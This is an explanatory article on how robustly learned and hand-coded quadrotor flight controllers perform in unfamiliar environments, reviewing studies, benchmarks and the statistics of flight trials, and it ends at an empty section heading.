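# Learned and hand-coded drone flight controllers in unfamiliar environments: the evidence on robustness

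## Learned and hand-coded flight control, and what counts as an unfamiliar environment

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. It climbs, tilts and turns by varying their speeds, and a flight computer must correct its orientation many times a second to keep it in the air. An autonomous quadrotor must also find its way past obstacles using an onboard camera or other sensor. Engineers build the software for this in two ways. In a hand-coded pipeline, they design the algorithms that locate the drone, map its surroundings, plan a path and follow it. A learned policy is a neural network, trained on examples or by trial and error, that turns sensor data or an estimate of the drone's state into flight commands or a short trajectory.

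Learned and hand-coded controllers can both fly drones well in places like those they were developed in. It is harder to judge how well each performs elsewhere, because the results depend on what has changed and how the experimenters ran the test.

### One camera frame in a hand-coded pipeline

When a drone with a depth camera flies towards a tree, the camera measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows. The software needs the camera's position to use those distances, so a state estimation stage works out the drone's position, speed and orientation, typically by combining camera images with accelerometer and gyroscope readings. The mapping stage then uses the measured distances to mark which cells of a three-dimensional grid contain something solid.

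Next comes the planner. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *EGO-Planner*, represent roughly the next seven metres of flight as a smooth curve, whose shape depends on about 25 control points. Their software shifts the points to reduce a total cost:

$$J = \lambda_s J_s + \lambda_c J_c + \lambda_d J_d$$

The term $J_s$ penalises abrupt changes of motion, $J_c$ penalises control points closer to an obstacle than a set clearance, and $J_d$ penalises speeds and accelerations beyond the drone's limits. The three $\lambda$ values are the weights on these terms. If the curve runs through the tree, a search algorithm finds a path round the trunk, and the collision term pushes the control points inside the tree towards that path. If the new curve requires more than the motors can deliver, the planner allows more time to fly it.

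A tracking controller turns the curve into thrust and rotation. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, describe a standard design, the geometric controller, which starts by computing a desired acceleration, in essence:

$$a_{des} = -K_p(p - p_d) - K_v(v - v_d) + g\,z + a_d$$

Here $p$ and $v$ are the drone's position and velocity, the subscript $d$ marks the values the curve prescribes, and $g\,z$ is an upward term that cancels gravity. The further the drone strays from the curve, the harder the controller pulls it back. A second loop of the same type tilts the drone to point its thrust in the required direction.

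Designers express their knowledge in such software through equations and the numbers they tune, such as the weights, the clearance and the gains $K_p$ and $K_v$. Although people often describe the software as "rules", it contains no list of if-then statements like "tree on the left, turn right". Zhou and colleagues call their seven-metre horizon and the 0.3-metre spacing of their control points empirical parameters. Values that work on one drone in one wood may work badly on another drone or in another wood, so hand-coded software too can meet conditions for which nobody tuned it. State estimation is a frequent weak point. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), which describes the third-placed system at a race in Abu Dhabi, attributes drifting position estimates in long, fast flights to conditions such as motion blur and a shortage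 of visual features. Such errors affect later stages of the pipeline. If the map puts a tree half a metre from its true place, even a faultless planner can send the drone into the trunk.

### The same frame in a learned policy

In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) feed a 100-by-60-pixel depth image into a network, together with the drone's velocity, attitude, altitude, previous command and displacement from the goal. Convolutional layers condense the image, a recurrent layer carries over information from earlier frames, and the last layers output a thrust and a desired roll, pitch and yaw 100 times a second. The network replaces mapping, planning and the part of the tracking controller that sets the desired tilt, without building a map or computing a trajectory.

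Other parts stay hand-coded. The network takes velocity and attitude as inputs, so the drone still needs state estimation. A safety filter checks each command against the nearest obstacle point and changes any that would bring the drone too close. A conventional flight controller then sets the rotor speeds.

Drone flight systems normally combine learned and hand-coded parts, but teams divide the work between them differently. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021), a network outputs short trajectories that a hand-coded controller tracks. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) puts a hand-coded state estimator between a network that detects racing gates and another that commands the motors directly. *FLYINGTRUST* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) classifies learned methods by whether networks replace perception, planning, control or some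 combination of them. According to *AgiPIX* (2026), most real platforms still rely on a hand-coded inner loop to control how fast the drone rotates. Comparisons of "learned" and "hand-coded" flight are therefore usually between two systems that share some hand-coded stages and differ in how they get from the image to a path.

Loquercio and colleagues' main argument for letting a network bridge that gap is that stages that run one after another add delay and compound each other's errors. The size of the delay depends on how the system is engineered. *FlightBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) timed several systems on a drone's onboard computer. EGO-Planner needed about 25 milliseconds per cycle, 24 of them for the map. The network from Loquercio and colleagues needed 27 milliseconds, and a lighter learned policy needed 12.

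### How a policy gets its training

In reinforcement learning, a program trains a neural network by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Zhang and colleagues flew 1,000 simulated quadrotors at once through 16 generated scenes of trees and cylinders. The reward rose with progress along the shortest clear route to the goal and fell with collisions, jerky commands and fast approaches to obstacles. Computing that route requires a full map, which is called privileged information because it is available in simulation but not to the drone in flight.

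Imitation learning trains a network to copy the choices of a human or algorithmic expert. Loquercio and colleagues used an expert that had information the network lacked, and trained the network in simulation to reproduce the expert's choices from noisy sensor data.

No simulator matches a real drone exactly. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics or images at random during training so that the real world falls within the range seen. Engineers can tune a hand-coded controller over the same random variation, and Kunapuli and colleagues tried this in simulation. They varied mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio, then tested each controller on 1,000 random samples with variation of up to 20%. Training with 40% variation cut the learned policy's position error from 12.4 to 11.3 centimetres, but tuning the hand-coded geometric controller over the same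 range raised its error from 16.3 to 21.6 centimetres. Kunapuli and colleagues think the geometric controller failed to absorb the variation because it has only eight adjustable gains.

### Layout, appearance and dynamics

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tuned on and those it is tested in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the conditions of each run as a "context" that stays fixed until the run ends. The context can affect the starting situation, what the sensors register and how the vehicle responds to commands. The survey's example is a self-driving car, which may meet a new city, new weather or a new road surface. For a drone the counterparts are these:

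- Layout: trees, walls or racing gates stand in other places or have other shapes.
- Appearance: the season or the light changes, so the same trees produce different pixels.
- Dynamics: wind, a weak battery or worn propellers change the motion that follows from a given command.

A system can withstand one of these and fail at another, depending largely on its inputs. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023) explains that the Loquercio policy uses depth images because they hold enough detail for navigation and are abstract enough to look alike in simulation and reality. Depth images do not record the colour of autumn leaves, but that colour can still affect a state estimator that tracks visual features in ordinary video.

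Both learned and hand-coded systems have performed worse when a drone's dynamics changed. Kunapuli and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator whose motors responded instantly and another in a simulator with realistic motor lag and limits, then tested both with the realistic motors. The first missed its target position by 86 centimetres on average, the second by 16. The mismatch affected the hand-coded geometric controller much less. Its error was 23 centimetres when tuned on the simple motors and 18 when tuned on the realistic ones. Li and colleagues found the reverse pattern among planners, which work a level above controllers. They simulated 36 drones, half of them with the specifications of real machines, whose maximum thrust averaged 2.3 times their weight. They give a ratio of 4.6 for the drone on which EGO-Planner's developers flew it. EGO-Planner and two other hand-coded planners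 succeeded much less often on the weaker drones, which could not carry out the planned manoeuvres. The success rate of the one learned policy in the comparison held steady.

In all three kinds of shift, a test environment can be a new sample of a familiar kind or a new kind altogether. If a policy trains among randomly placed upright trees and then flies through a fresh random arrangement of them, the layout is new but comes from the same process. Zhang and colleagues set a harder test by training their policy among trees and cylinders, then testing it in scenes with slanted cylinders, frames and thin poles. Papers call both sorts of environment "unseen", and both count as zero-shot deployment, which means flying in a new setting with no further training or tuning there, but success in the first sort is weak evidence of success in the second. For dynamics, the boundary between the two can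 be numerical. A policy trained with masses up to 20% above and below the nominal value is interpolating when it carries 10% extra and extrapolating when it carries 50%.

The survey measures how much a shift reduces performance using the generalisation gap, which is performance in training conditions minus performance in test conditions. The gap alone can mislead, because a system that crashes everywhere has a gap of zero. A useful experiment therefore reports performance in both conditions.

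### What a fair comparison needs

An experimenter can attribute a difference in results to the controllers only if both have the same sensor, speed and courses, the baseline is competently tuned, and there are enough flights. Few studies meet all these conditions. Yu and colleagues come close in simulation. They gave the six methods that navigate by onboard vision the same simulated depth camera, fed the outputs into one control stack and set a common top speed of 3 m/s. However, one of the six, a learned policy, had no speed setting and flew much faster. Two further methods had privileged information about the obstacles and served only as an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues used common courses and target speeds but let each rival method keep its native inputs, so part of any difference in their results may come from what each system could observe.

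Kunapuli and colleagues reviewed earlier papers in which reinforcement learning had beaten geometric control and found three recurring disadvantages for the geometric controller. The researchers had optimised the network against a precise objective but set the geometric controller's gains by hand. They had often tuned those gains on hovering and then tested on fast curves. They had also left out the terms that describe how the curve will continue, such as $a_d$ in the equation above. With all three corrected, the average position error over 1,000 simulated runs was 11.9 centimetres for the learned policy and 15.8 for the geometric controller. The learned policy recovered faster from a large initial disturbance, but the geometric controller settled closer to the target. Research on hand-coded planners is open to the same criticism, since Zhou and colleagues compared EGO-Planner with two rivals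 that they had left at their default parameters.

A drone's success rate, the share of flights that reach the goal without a crash, is hard to interpret without the flight speed, because flying faster makes the task harder. At a braking deceleration of 10 m/s², a drone needs 0.45 metres to stop from 3 m/s and about 4 metres from 9 m/s, plus the distance it covers while its software reacts. *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (2024) identifies the delay between perception and action, along with errors in following the planned path, as crucial limits on how aggressively a drone can fly. In the simulated courses of Zhang and colleagues, EGO-Planner succeeded in 71% of 160 flights at a target speed of 3 m/s but in only one of 160 at 5 m/s. Their own policy fell from 97% at 3 m/s to 57% at 9 m/s.

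The target speed is not enough either, because some systems fly below it. At the 9 m/s setting, another learned policy, DiffPhys, succeeded in 51% of flights, close to the 57% for the policy from Zhang and colleagues. But DiffPhys's speed levelled off near 3 m/s, while the policy from Zhang and colleagues averaged 7.6 m/s in its successful flights. The learned policy that held steady on weak drones in the tests by Li and colleagues flew at 1 m/s under a limit of 4 m/s. Slow flight puts little demand on the motors, which may partly explain why the policy held steady.

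### How many flights are enough

Ten flights per setting is common in this field, but too few to measure performance precisely. Yu and colleagues averaged over ten runs, Li and colleagues flew ten for each pairing of drone and scene, and Zhang and colleagues made ten real indoor flights for each combination of speed and clutter.

Suppose a drone completes all ten. Its true success rate $p$, the share it would complete over endless flights under the same conditions, could still be well below 100%. The chance of ten successes in a row is $p^{10}$. The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the lower end of a 95% interval by asking how small $p$ can be before a result this good has a chance of only 2.5%:

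$$p^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

The interval therefore runs from about 69% to 100%. For nine successes in ten, the same method gives about 55% to 99.7%. Other formulas give slightly different intervals. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists Wilson intervals of 72% to 100% for ten successes and 60% to 98% for nine. The exact method has the advantage that its stated confidence holds for any number of trials, as *CORE-RL* (2026) explains.

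Comparisons between two systems are even weaker. Suppose one drone completes all ten of its flights and another completes seven of ten. If the two were equally good, all three crashes would still fall to the same drone by chance about one time in five. According to the calculation in *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a true completion rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 flights per system, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

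High reliability is the most expensive claim to support. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of flights fail, an experimenter needs a run of successes so long that a drone with a 1% failure rate would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That means 299 flights without a failure. A single crash along the way raises the requirement to 473.

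All these figures assume that the flights are independent, but real flights often are not. Ten flights on one afternoon share a battery type, a breeze and an operator. Ten flights down the same path through the same wood also share every tree, so they measure how reliably the drone flies that path and reveal little about woods in general. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about robot hands, where tests on unfamiliar objects should be counted by the number of objects, however often the robot grasps each one. Tests of a drone in unfamiliar surroundings should likewise be counted by the number of different courses.

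## Forest flight after training only in simulation

In 2021 Loquercio and colleagues trained a drone's navigation network entirely in simulation, then flew the drone through forests, snowy mountain terrain, ruins and other places that the training had not included. It averaged up to 10 m/s. Earlier systems with comparable sensors, motors and computers had averaged at most 2.29 m/s in similar surroundings. Later teams have also trained networks entirely in simulation, among simple obstacles and with distance measurements as the main input, but have changed how the networks learn.

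These studies are good evidence that a policy trained only on simulated shapes can fly through real forest without further training. They are much weaker evidence that learned policies handle unfamiliar forests better than hand-coded pipelines, because no team flew both kinds of controller through the same forest.

### An expert with a map and a student with a camera

The expert that the 2021 network learned to imitate was a planning program whose privileged information was the drone's exact state and a complete three-dimensional map of the scene. Its task was to find good trajectories for the next second of flight. It gave each candidate trajectory $\tau$ a cost:

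$$c(\tau) = \int_0^1 \left[\lambda_c\, C(\tau(t)) + (\tau(t)-\tau_{ref}(t))^\top Q\,(\tau(t)-\tau_{ref}(t))\right] dt$$

The second term penalises distance from a reference path $\tau_{ref}$, and the matrix $Q$ sets how heavily each kind of deviation counts. The first term penalises closeness to obstacles. The expert treated the drone as a sphere of radius $r = 0.2$ metres. If the nearest obstacle point was at distance $d$, the collision penalty was:

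$$C = \begin{cases} 4 - d^2/r^2 & \text{if } d \le 2r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The penalty therefore starts when an obstacle comes within 0.4 metres. Its weight is $\lambda_c = 1000$, so a near-collision scores far worse than a modest detour.

A drone facing a tree can usually pass on either side, so the expert looked for several good trajectories. It used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm to sample trajectories with probability proportional to $e^{-c}$, where $c$ is a trajectory's cost. The algorithm randomly changes the current trajectory and always accepts the result if the cost falls. If the cost rises, it accepts the result with probability $e^{-(c_{new}-c_{old})}$. Because it sometimes accepts a worse trajectory, the search can move from a route on the left of the tree to one on the right. The expert sampled about 50,000 trajectories at each step, discarded those that hit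 something and kept the three with the lowest cost. To keep the expert from steering into dead ends beyond its one-second horizon, Loquercio and colleagues first computed a collision-free route to the goal and had it sample around that route. This procedure was too slow to run in flight.

The student network received only what a real drone can measure or estimate: a depth image, its velocity and attitude, and the direction of a point one second ahead on the reference path. From these it predicted three trajectories, each a list of ten positions 0.1 seconds apart, and a collision cost for each. If the expert's trajectories passed a tree on both sides, a network with a single output would tend towards their average, which runs into the trunk. The training loss therefore compared each expert trajectory with all three predictions, weighting the closest at 0.95 and the other two at 0.025 each.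 When the team cut the output to one trajectory, the success rate fell.

Hand-coded software then fitted a smooth polynomial to each candidate trajectory, starting from the drone's current position, velocity and acceleration, and rescaled it to the chosen speed. Among candidates whose predicted collision costs were within about 5% of the lowest, it picked the one that needed the least control effort. A hand-coded model predictive controller followed that trajectory, repeatedly using a model of the drone to optimise the next moments of flight. The network updated its predictions about 25 times a second, and the controller issued commands 100 times a second.

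If the student had trained only on the expert's flights, its training data would not have included the situations its mistakes lead to. The team therefore let the student fly in simulation and had the expert supply the correct output for each state the student reached. At first, the drone followed the student only when the drone was very close to the safe route, and the permitted distance grew as training went on.

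The 850 training scenes were plain, each with either simulated trees or simple convex shapes (ellipsoids, cuboids and cylinders) scattered at random over uneven ground. They yielded about 90,000 training samples. The depth images were more realistic than the scenery because the team computed them by stereo matching from a simulated pair of cameras, which leaves gaps and errors like those of a real depth camera. A version trained on colour images performed much worse.

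### The simulated comparison

Loquercio and colleagues compared the policy with two hand-coded planners in four simulated settings: a forest, a wall with one narrow gap, a disaster zone and a city street. One planner, FastPlanner, builds a map from successive depth images and plans a path through it. The other, which they call Reactive, keeps no map and uses the latest depth image to pick the best of a fixed set of manoeuvres. Each method made ten runs at each speed in the forest and at the gap. The forest had one tree per 25 square metres, with trunks about 0.6 metres thick.

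| Average speed | Learned policy | FastPlanner | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | All runs in the forest and through the gap | All runs in the forest, but some failures in the disaster zone and street | All runs in the forest, none through the gap |
| 5 m/s | All runs in the forest and through the gap | Up to half the runs through the gap | Up to 90% in the disaster zone and street, none through the gap |
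| 7 m/s | 8 of 10 through the gap, up to 100% in the disaster zone and street | None through the gap | None through the gap |
| 10 m/s | 6 of 10 in the forest, 8 of 10 in the street | None in the forest | None in the forest, as few as 2 of 10 in the disaster zone and street |

The four settings differed in how unfamiliar they were to the policy. The test forest came from the same random process as the training forests. For the gap, the team gave the policy extra training on 100 simulated walls with a single opening. The disaster zone and the street were better tests of new shapes, since they contained collapsed buildings, crashed cars, lamp posts and traffic signs. At 10 m/s the policy did slightly better in the unfamiliar street than in the familiar kind of forest. Crowding seems to have mattered more than novelty. When the team thinned the forest to one tree per 49 square metres, the success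 rate at 10 m/s rose from 60% to 90%.

Speed was the main difficulty for the hand-coded planners too. Loquercio and colleagues acknowledge that FastPlanner's developers had demonstrated it only up to 3 m/s. It completed every forest run at that speed. Above 3 m/s it was outside the conditions it had been built for, while the learned policy had been designed for those speeds. The forest results therefore support a claim about fast flight, but they do not show that FastPlanner copes badly with an unfamiliar arrangement of trees.

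### Delay and noisy depth

To find out why speed hurt the hand-coded planners, the team simulated a drone flying at a pole 1.5 metres thick from 6 metres away. They worked out the highest speed at which a sideways dodge is physically possible:

$$v_{max} = \frac{s}{t_s + t_p + t_{rot} + t_{move}}$$

Here $s$ is the distance at which the camera measures depth reliably, 6 metres. The drone may wait $t_s = 66$ milliseconds for the next image, then needs $t_p$ to process it and $t_{rot} = 125$ milliseconds to tilt. Moving clear at full thrust takes about another 243 milliseconds, based on the values the team gives. On a desktop computer, FastPlanner took 65 milliseconds to process an image, Reactive 19 and the learned policy 10. The resulting speed limits are 12.0, 13.2 and 13.5 m/s, respectively. FastPlanner's longer processing time alone therefore lowers its top speed by only about a tenth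 compared with the learned policy.

The simulated runs, ten at each speed, showed much larger differences. With perfect depth measurements, all three methods dodged the pole every time up to 5 m/s. The learned policy had no failures up to 7 m/s and succeeded in 60% of runs at 10 m/s. FastPlanner mapped the pole in time but often commanded the drone to stop, which led to crashes at high speed. With depth from stereo matching, FastPlanner failed every run at 5 m/s and above. Reactive's success rate fell by 30% at 7 m/s. The learned policy's success rate fell by 10% at 10 m/s and did not fall at lower speeds.

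Loquercio and colleagues attribute FastPlanner's collapse to its filtering. To avoid mapping false readings, it adds an obstacle to its map only after detecting it two or three times. At 15 images a second, two extra images add about 133 milliseconds, which by the formula above lowers the speed limit to roughly 9.5 m/s. Because that is still well above 5 m/s, something else must have contributed, perhaps the planner's tendency to brake or a shorter effective sensing range in noisy images.

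The learned policy had an advantage in this test because it had trained on depth images from the same stereo-matching method. The result shows the value of training on realistic sensor errors, but not how the policy would handle unfamiliar kinds of error. In another simulated test, the team added errors to the estimated state, using values measured on fast real flights. The policy's performance did not change at 3 m/s and fell by 5% to 10% at higher speeds. FastPlanner also tolerated these errors fairly well, but Reactive's performance dropped sharply.

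### Fifty-six real flights

The real drone weighed 890 grams and could produce thrust 4.4 times its weight. In most flights it had to follow a straight 40-metre reference path that would have led it into an obstacle. Some forest flights followed a circle with a 6-metre radius.

| Place | Average speed | Flights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests and snowy mountain terrain | 3 and 5 m/s | 21, including those at 10 m/s | No crashes |
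| Forests and snowy mountain terrain | 7 m/s | 10 | 8 successes |
| Forests and snowy mountain terrain | 10 m/s | Included in the 21 above | 60% success |
| Ruins, a derailed train and other human-made sites | 3 to 7 m/s | 19 | No crashes |
| Gap about 0.8 metres wide in a hangar wall | 3 and 5 m/s | 6 | No crashes |

The system was trained on artificial trees and simple solids, so 19 flights without a crash among wreckage and buildings is a strong result. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 82% to 100%. The interval for eight successes in ten at 7 m/s is much wider, about 44% to 97%. The flights covered forests of different types and densities, so they sample several layouts.

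Both failures at 7 m/s happened because the drone was rotating quickly and obstacles entered the camera's view late. At 10 m/s, most failures happened near openings less than a metre wide. Loquercio and colleagues also point to differences between the simulated and real drone at that speed, such as air resistance, motor delay and falling battery voltage. The layout and appearance of the surroundings differed greatly from those in training but caused little trouble, while differences in dynamics became a problem as the speed rose.

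The team did not include FastPlanner or Reactive in the real flights. The only comparison was with a commercial drone, the Skydio R1, at the hangar gap. The Skydio failed all three attempts, stopping twice and hitting the wall once. The test was uneven because the team could not set the Skydio's speed, which they later estimated at 2.7 m/s, and made it approach the gap by having it follow a person, whereas the learned policy had received its extra training on walls with gaps. The Skydio may also have been behaving as its designers intended when it stopped in front of the narrow opening.

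### Learning without an expert

The 2021 method depends on the quality of its expert, which often found no clear trajectory at 10 m/s or more, even with a full map. *Back to Newton's Laws* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no expert. It trains the network in a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in a command would alter the drone's later motion. In each training run, the network flies for ten simulated seconds. The program adds up penalties for straying from the desired speed, approaching obstacles and moving jerkily, then works backwards through the simulated physics to calculate how to adjust the network. The method needed a tenth as many samples as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to reach its highest reward.

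One of the obstacle penalties grows with the speed at which the drone approaches the nearest surface, so a policy can reduce it by slowing down as well as by turning away. The 2021 policy, by contrast, tends to hold a constant speed. The training scenes again contained only randomly placed simple shapes, here planes, cuboids, spheres and cylinders. The simulation treated the drone as a point mass, with air resistance and control delay set to match the real drone.

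According to the supplement to *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics*, the journal version of the paper, the software reduces each depth image to just 16 by 12 pixels before passing it to the network. Each pixel keeps the nearest reading in a small block of the original image. The network can then run in under 4 milliseconds on a $21 computer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried images of 128 by 96 pixels, which gave better results in training but lower success rates and speeds in testing. They suspect that the network overfitted, meaning that it came to rely on details peculiar to the training scenes. However, they also used a different image-processing network for the sharper images, so resolution may not be the whole explanation.

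Their policy can also fly without a separate estimate of position or velocity. The team tested this on a real course with cubes and trees, making ten flights at each of 4, 7 and 10 m/s. The version without velocity estimates reached the goal every time, as did a version that received accurate velocities from an external motion-capture system. A third version, which used an onboard estimator, crashed more often, especially at high speed. For this policy, the estimator was less reliable than the network, and a drone in a real forest has no motion-capture system to use instead.

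Zhang, Hu and colleagues flew the drone in dense forests, city parks and indoor spaces that its training had not included. In one forest flight it reached 20 m/s, double the top speed they cite for the 2021 policy. The two teams flew different drones in different forests, so the figures do not show how much of the increase in speed came from the training method.

The comparison with other methods took place in simulation, with ten runs at each of five target speeds from 4 to 22 m/s. The hand-coded planner was Ego v2, a later version of EGO-Planner for groups of drones. It did fairly well below 3 m/s and much worse at higher speeds. Its developers' real flights had averaged about 2 m/s, so this was another test of a hand-coded planner well above the speeds its developers had demonstrated.

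The comparison also included the 2021 policy, whose results are more informative about unfamiliar surroundings. It performed well in the simulated forest, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that it had been trained there. In an urban scene its success rate was very low, although Loquercio's team had reported eight successes in ten at 10 m/s in a simulated street. The two teams used different urban scenes, and Zhang and Hu's team may have set up the policy less well than its developers would have. Even so, good results in one unfamiliar street clearly don't guarantee good results in another. The preprint reports a 90% success rate for the new policy in complex environments, against 60% for the previous best approach. In the abstract of the journal version, *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep the 90% figure but claim only "enhanced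 robustness" over earlier approaches.

### Walls, dead ends and five flights under trees

The differentiable-physics policy keeps the drone pointing at its goal. Among tree trunks this works well, since a small sidestep is usually enough. When a wall or hillside blocks the way, the drone may have to turn and fly somewhere its camera is not yet looking. Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, extended the policy so that it also chooses which way to face, and trained it with a map of travel times. For each point $x$ in a training scene, the map gives the shortest time $T(x)$ needed to reach the goal, which satisfies

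$$|\nabla T(x)|\,F(x) = 1$$

where $F(x)$ is the speed allowed at that point. The team made $F$ smaller near obstacles. The direction in which $T$ falls fastest is the start of the quickest safe route, even if that route first leads away from the goal. Training encouraged the drone to fly in this direction, and in flight the policy had to infer it from depth images alone.

In 1,350 simulated flights through 11 unfamiliar scenes, the new policy succeeded 86% of the time, much more often than the policy it was based on. All the policies did poorly in one scene, Mine, which has a maze-like corridor. Lee and colleagues say that their policy has trouble backtracking. It has no map, so its only record of where the drone has been is the network's internal memory. A hand-coded pipeline that stores a map has the information it needs to turn back, but the comparison included no hand-coded planners,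 so it does not show whether one would have escaped the maze.

Lee and colleagues list every outdoor flight, which is unusual in this field. They made 15 flights in an outdoor arena and five under trees with dense foliage and underbrush. Some of the outdoor tests were at night. The five forest flights covered 22.5, 52.9, 74.6, 70.1 and 61.3 metres, with top speeds between 2.8 and 3.8 m/s. The drone did not crash in any of the 20 flights, totalling 589 metres. However, five successes in five forest flights are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. The speeds were also modest, in the range where FastPlanner had completed every run in the simulated forest of 2021.

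The same team's real drone needed a thrust command about 15% higher than expected to hover, a mismatch the team had not measured in advance. A policy trained with normal gravity commanded the expected thrust, and the drone sank. The team trained another policy with domain randomisation, varying gravity at random between simulated flights so that the policy had to adjust its thrust according to how the drone was moving. That policy raised its thrust to as much as 1.3 times the expected value, and the drone climbed to the right height and stayed there.

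### Two policies from August 2026

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Primitive*, returned to imitation. Their expert computes a set of smooth two-second trajectories, removes those that would hit an obstacle and picks one that makes good progress towards the target without unnecessary curves. The network imitates its choices using 666 points from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It outputs nine numbers, three for each direction of motion, which complete a polynomial for the drone's position:

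$$p(t) = v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2}a_0 t^2 + c_3 t^3 + c_4 t^4 + c_5 t^5$$

The drone's current velocity $v_0$ and acceleration $a_0$ fix the first two terms, so each new trajectory continues smoothly from its current motion. The network outputs $c_3$, $c_4$ and $c_5$.

The drone flew 60 metres through a real forest with about one tree per 6 square metres, roughly four times the density of the crowded simulated forest of 2021, though the trunks were half as thick. Tilted wooden stakes surrounded the trees. The drone reached 6.10 m/s and took less than 12 seconds, with no collision. It also flew through a denser wood where the narrowest passage was under 0.8 metres. Liu and colleagues do not say how many flights they made, so these flights show that the system can do the task but not how often it succeeds. The system was a hybrid, because a separate hand-coded program checked each trajectory against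 a grid map of obstacles and could call for a new one.

In *PILOT*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate a model predictive controller that was given the position of every obstacle. The network receives the ten most recent depth images, which help it account for obstacles that have left the camera's view. The real drone flew about 15 metres through a wooded area to its target. The team gives no speed, tree density or number of flights for this test, so this is the weakest of the forest results. The real drone also flew through an indoor space and among pillars outdoors.

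Both teams compared their policies with hand-coded planners only in simulation. Liu's team tested FastPlanner, EGO-Planner and Super, a more recent hand-coded planner, with their default settings. FastPlanner and EGO-Planner did much worse as the speed rose, but Super did not. At average speeds of about 6 m/s, both Super and the learned policy succeeded in more than 80% of flights, and Liu and colleagues describe their success rates as comparable. They claim that their policy flies straighter paths and computes faster. Super's performance weakens the general argument from the 2021 results, because it kept up with the learned policy at twice the speed FastPlanner was built for.

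Liu and colleagues then flew their policy 150 times on each of two new kinds of map. It succeeded in 90.7% of flights in a map scanned from real forests and 83.3% in irregular terrain resembling caves and mountains, compared with 97.2% of 250 earlier flights in dense maps like those used in training. The new routes were also somewhat longer, which may explain part of the drop. The team did not fly the hand-coded planners on these maps, so there is no way to tell whether their success rates would have fallen more or less.

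The PILOT comparison does include changes of shape. Each method flew 100 times in each of six simulated arenas that were absent from the policy's training:

| Arena | PILOT | EGO-Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse cylinders | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate cylinders | 100% | 79% |
| Dense cylinders | 96% | 78% |
| Tilted cylinders | 91% | 74% |
| Cubes | 97% | 88% |
| Gates with a 1.3-metre opening | 83% | 100% |

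PILOT had a higher success rate than EGO-Planner in four arenas, but this does not show that changes in obstacle shape affected it less. In the tilted arena, a moderate change in which the cylinders leaned by up to 30 degrees, PILOT's success rate fell by nine percentage points and EGO-Planner's by five, but 100 flights per arena are too few to establish a difference that small. At the gates, EGO-Planner had the higher success rate and made no errors, while a version of PILOT that saw only the latest depth image failed every time. Zhang, Xue and colleagues suggest that a higher-level planner could guide their policy through narrow passages by supplying waypoints or a safe corridor, which would return part of the route-finding to a separate planning stage.

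## Learned and hand-coded planners tested on the same obstacle courses

In most of the forest studies, a team presented its own new learned policy and chose the hand-coded planners to compare it with. Benchmarks test several planners of both kinds on the same courses, and two of them appear to disagree. *FlightBench*, by Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, found that hand-coded planners were competitive with learned ones and flew more smoothly. In the February 2026 tests by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, the hand-coded EGO-Planner failed almost every flight at 5 m/s, while the team's own hybrid system succeeded in 96% of its flights.

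Differences in speed explain much of the disagreement. At about 3 m/s, a good hand-coded planner does as well as most learned policies on the same course. At about 5 or 6 m/s and above, the better learned policies succeed more often, but their lead varies greatly between tests.

### Eight planners and three measures of difficulty

Six of the eight planners in FlightBench navigate with an onboard depth camera. Three of the six are hand-coded, and all three build a grid map:

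- EGO-Planner replans only the stretch of its path where a new obstacle has appeared.
- FastPlanner plans in two stages, first searching for a flyable path and then smoothing it. It also computes the distance from each point in the map to the nearest obstacle.
- TGK-Planner also plans in two stages but does without the distance map.

The other three are learned:

- Agile is the 2021 policy from Loquercio's team.
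- LPA comes from two rounds of training. Reinforcement learning first produces a teacher with privileged information, using a reward that takes account of what the camera can see. A student network then learns to imitate the teacher from camera images. It outputs thrust and rotation rates directly.
- NPE learns by reinforcement learning, with guidance from a second policy that is not itself an expert.

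The other two planners, SBMT and LMT, have privileged information about the obstacles. SBMT is a search program that takes about five minutes to compute a fast trajectory. LMT is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to finish in the shortest time.

Yu and colleagues also measure how hard each course is by computing three scores along a guide path, a clear route that a search program finds from start to goal. For the narrowness score, they fill the free space along the path with spheres that just fit between the obstacles, and the score rises as the smaller spheres shrink. For the blocked-view score, they place an imaginary camera at points along the path and measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in each part of the image. Close obstacles near the centre of the view raise this score most.

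The third score measures the sharpness of the turns. For a path of length $L$ metres with turns of $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ degrees, it is:

$$A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_i \left(e^{\theta_i/30} - 1\right)$$

On a 20-metre path, one 30-degree turn scores $(e^1 - 1)/20 \approx 0.09$, and one right-angle turn scores $(e^3 - 1)/20 \approx 0.95$. Three separate 30-degree turns also total 90 degrees but score only 0.26. The formula therefore gives most weight to sudden turns, which can leave a drone facing a wall that its camera could not have detected before the turn.

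### Results on the sharpest turns

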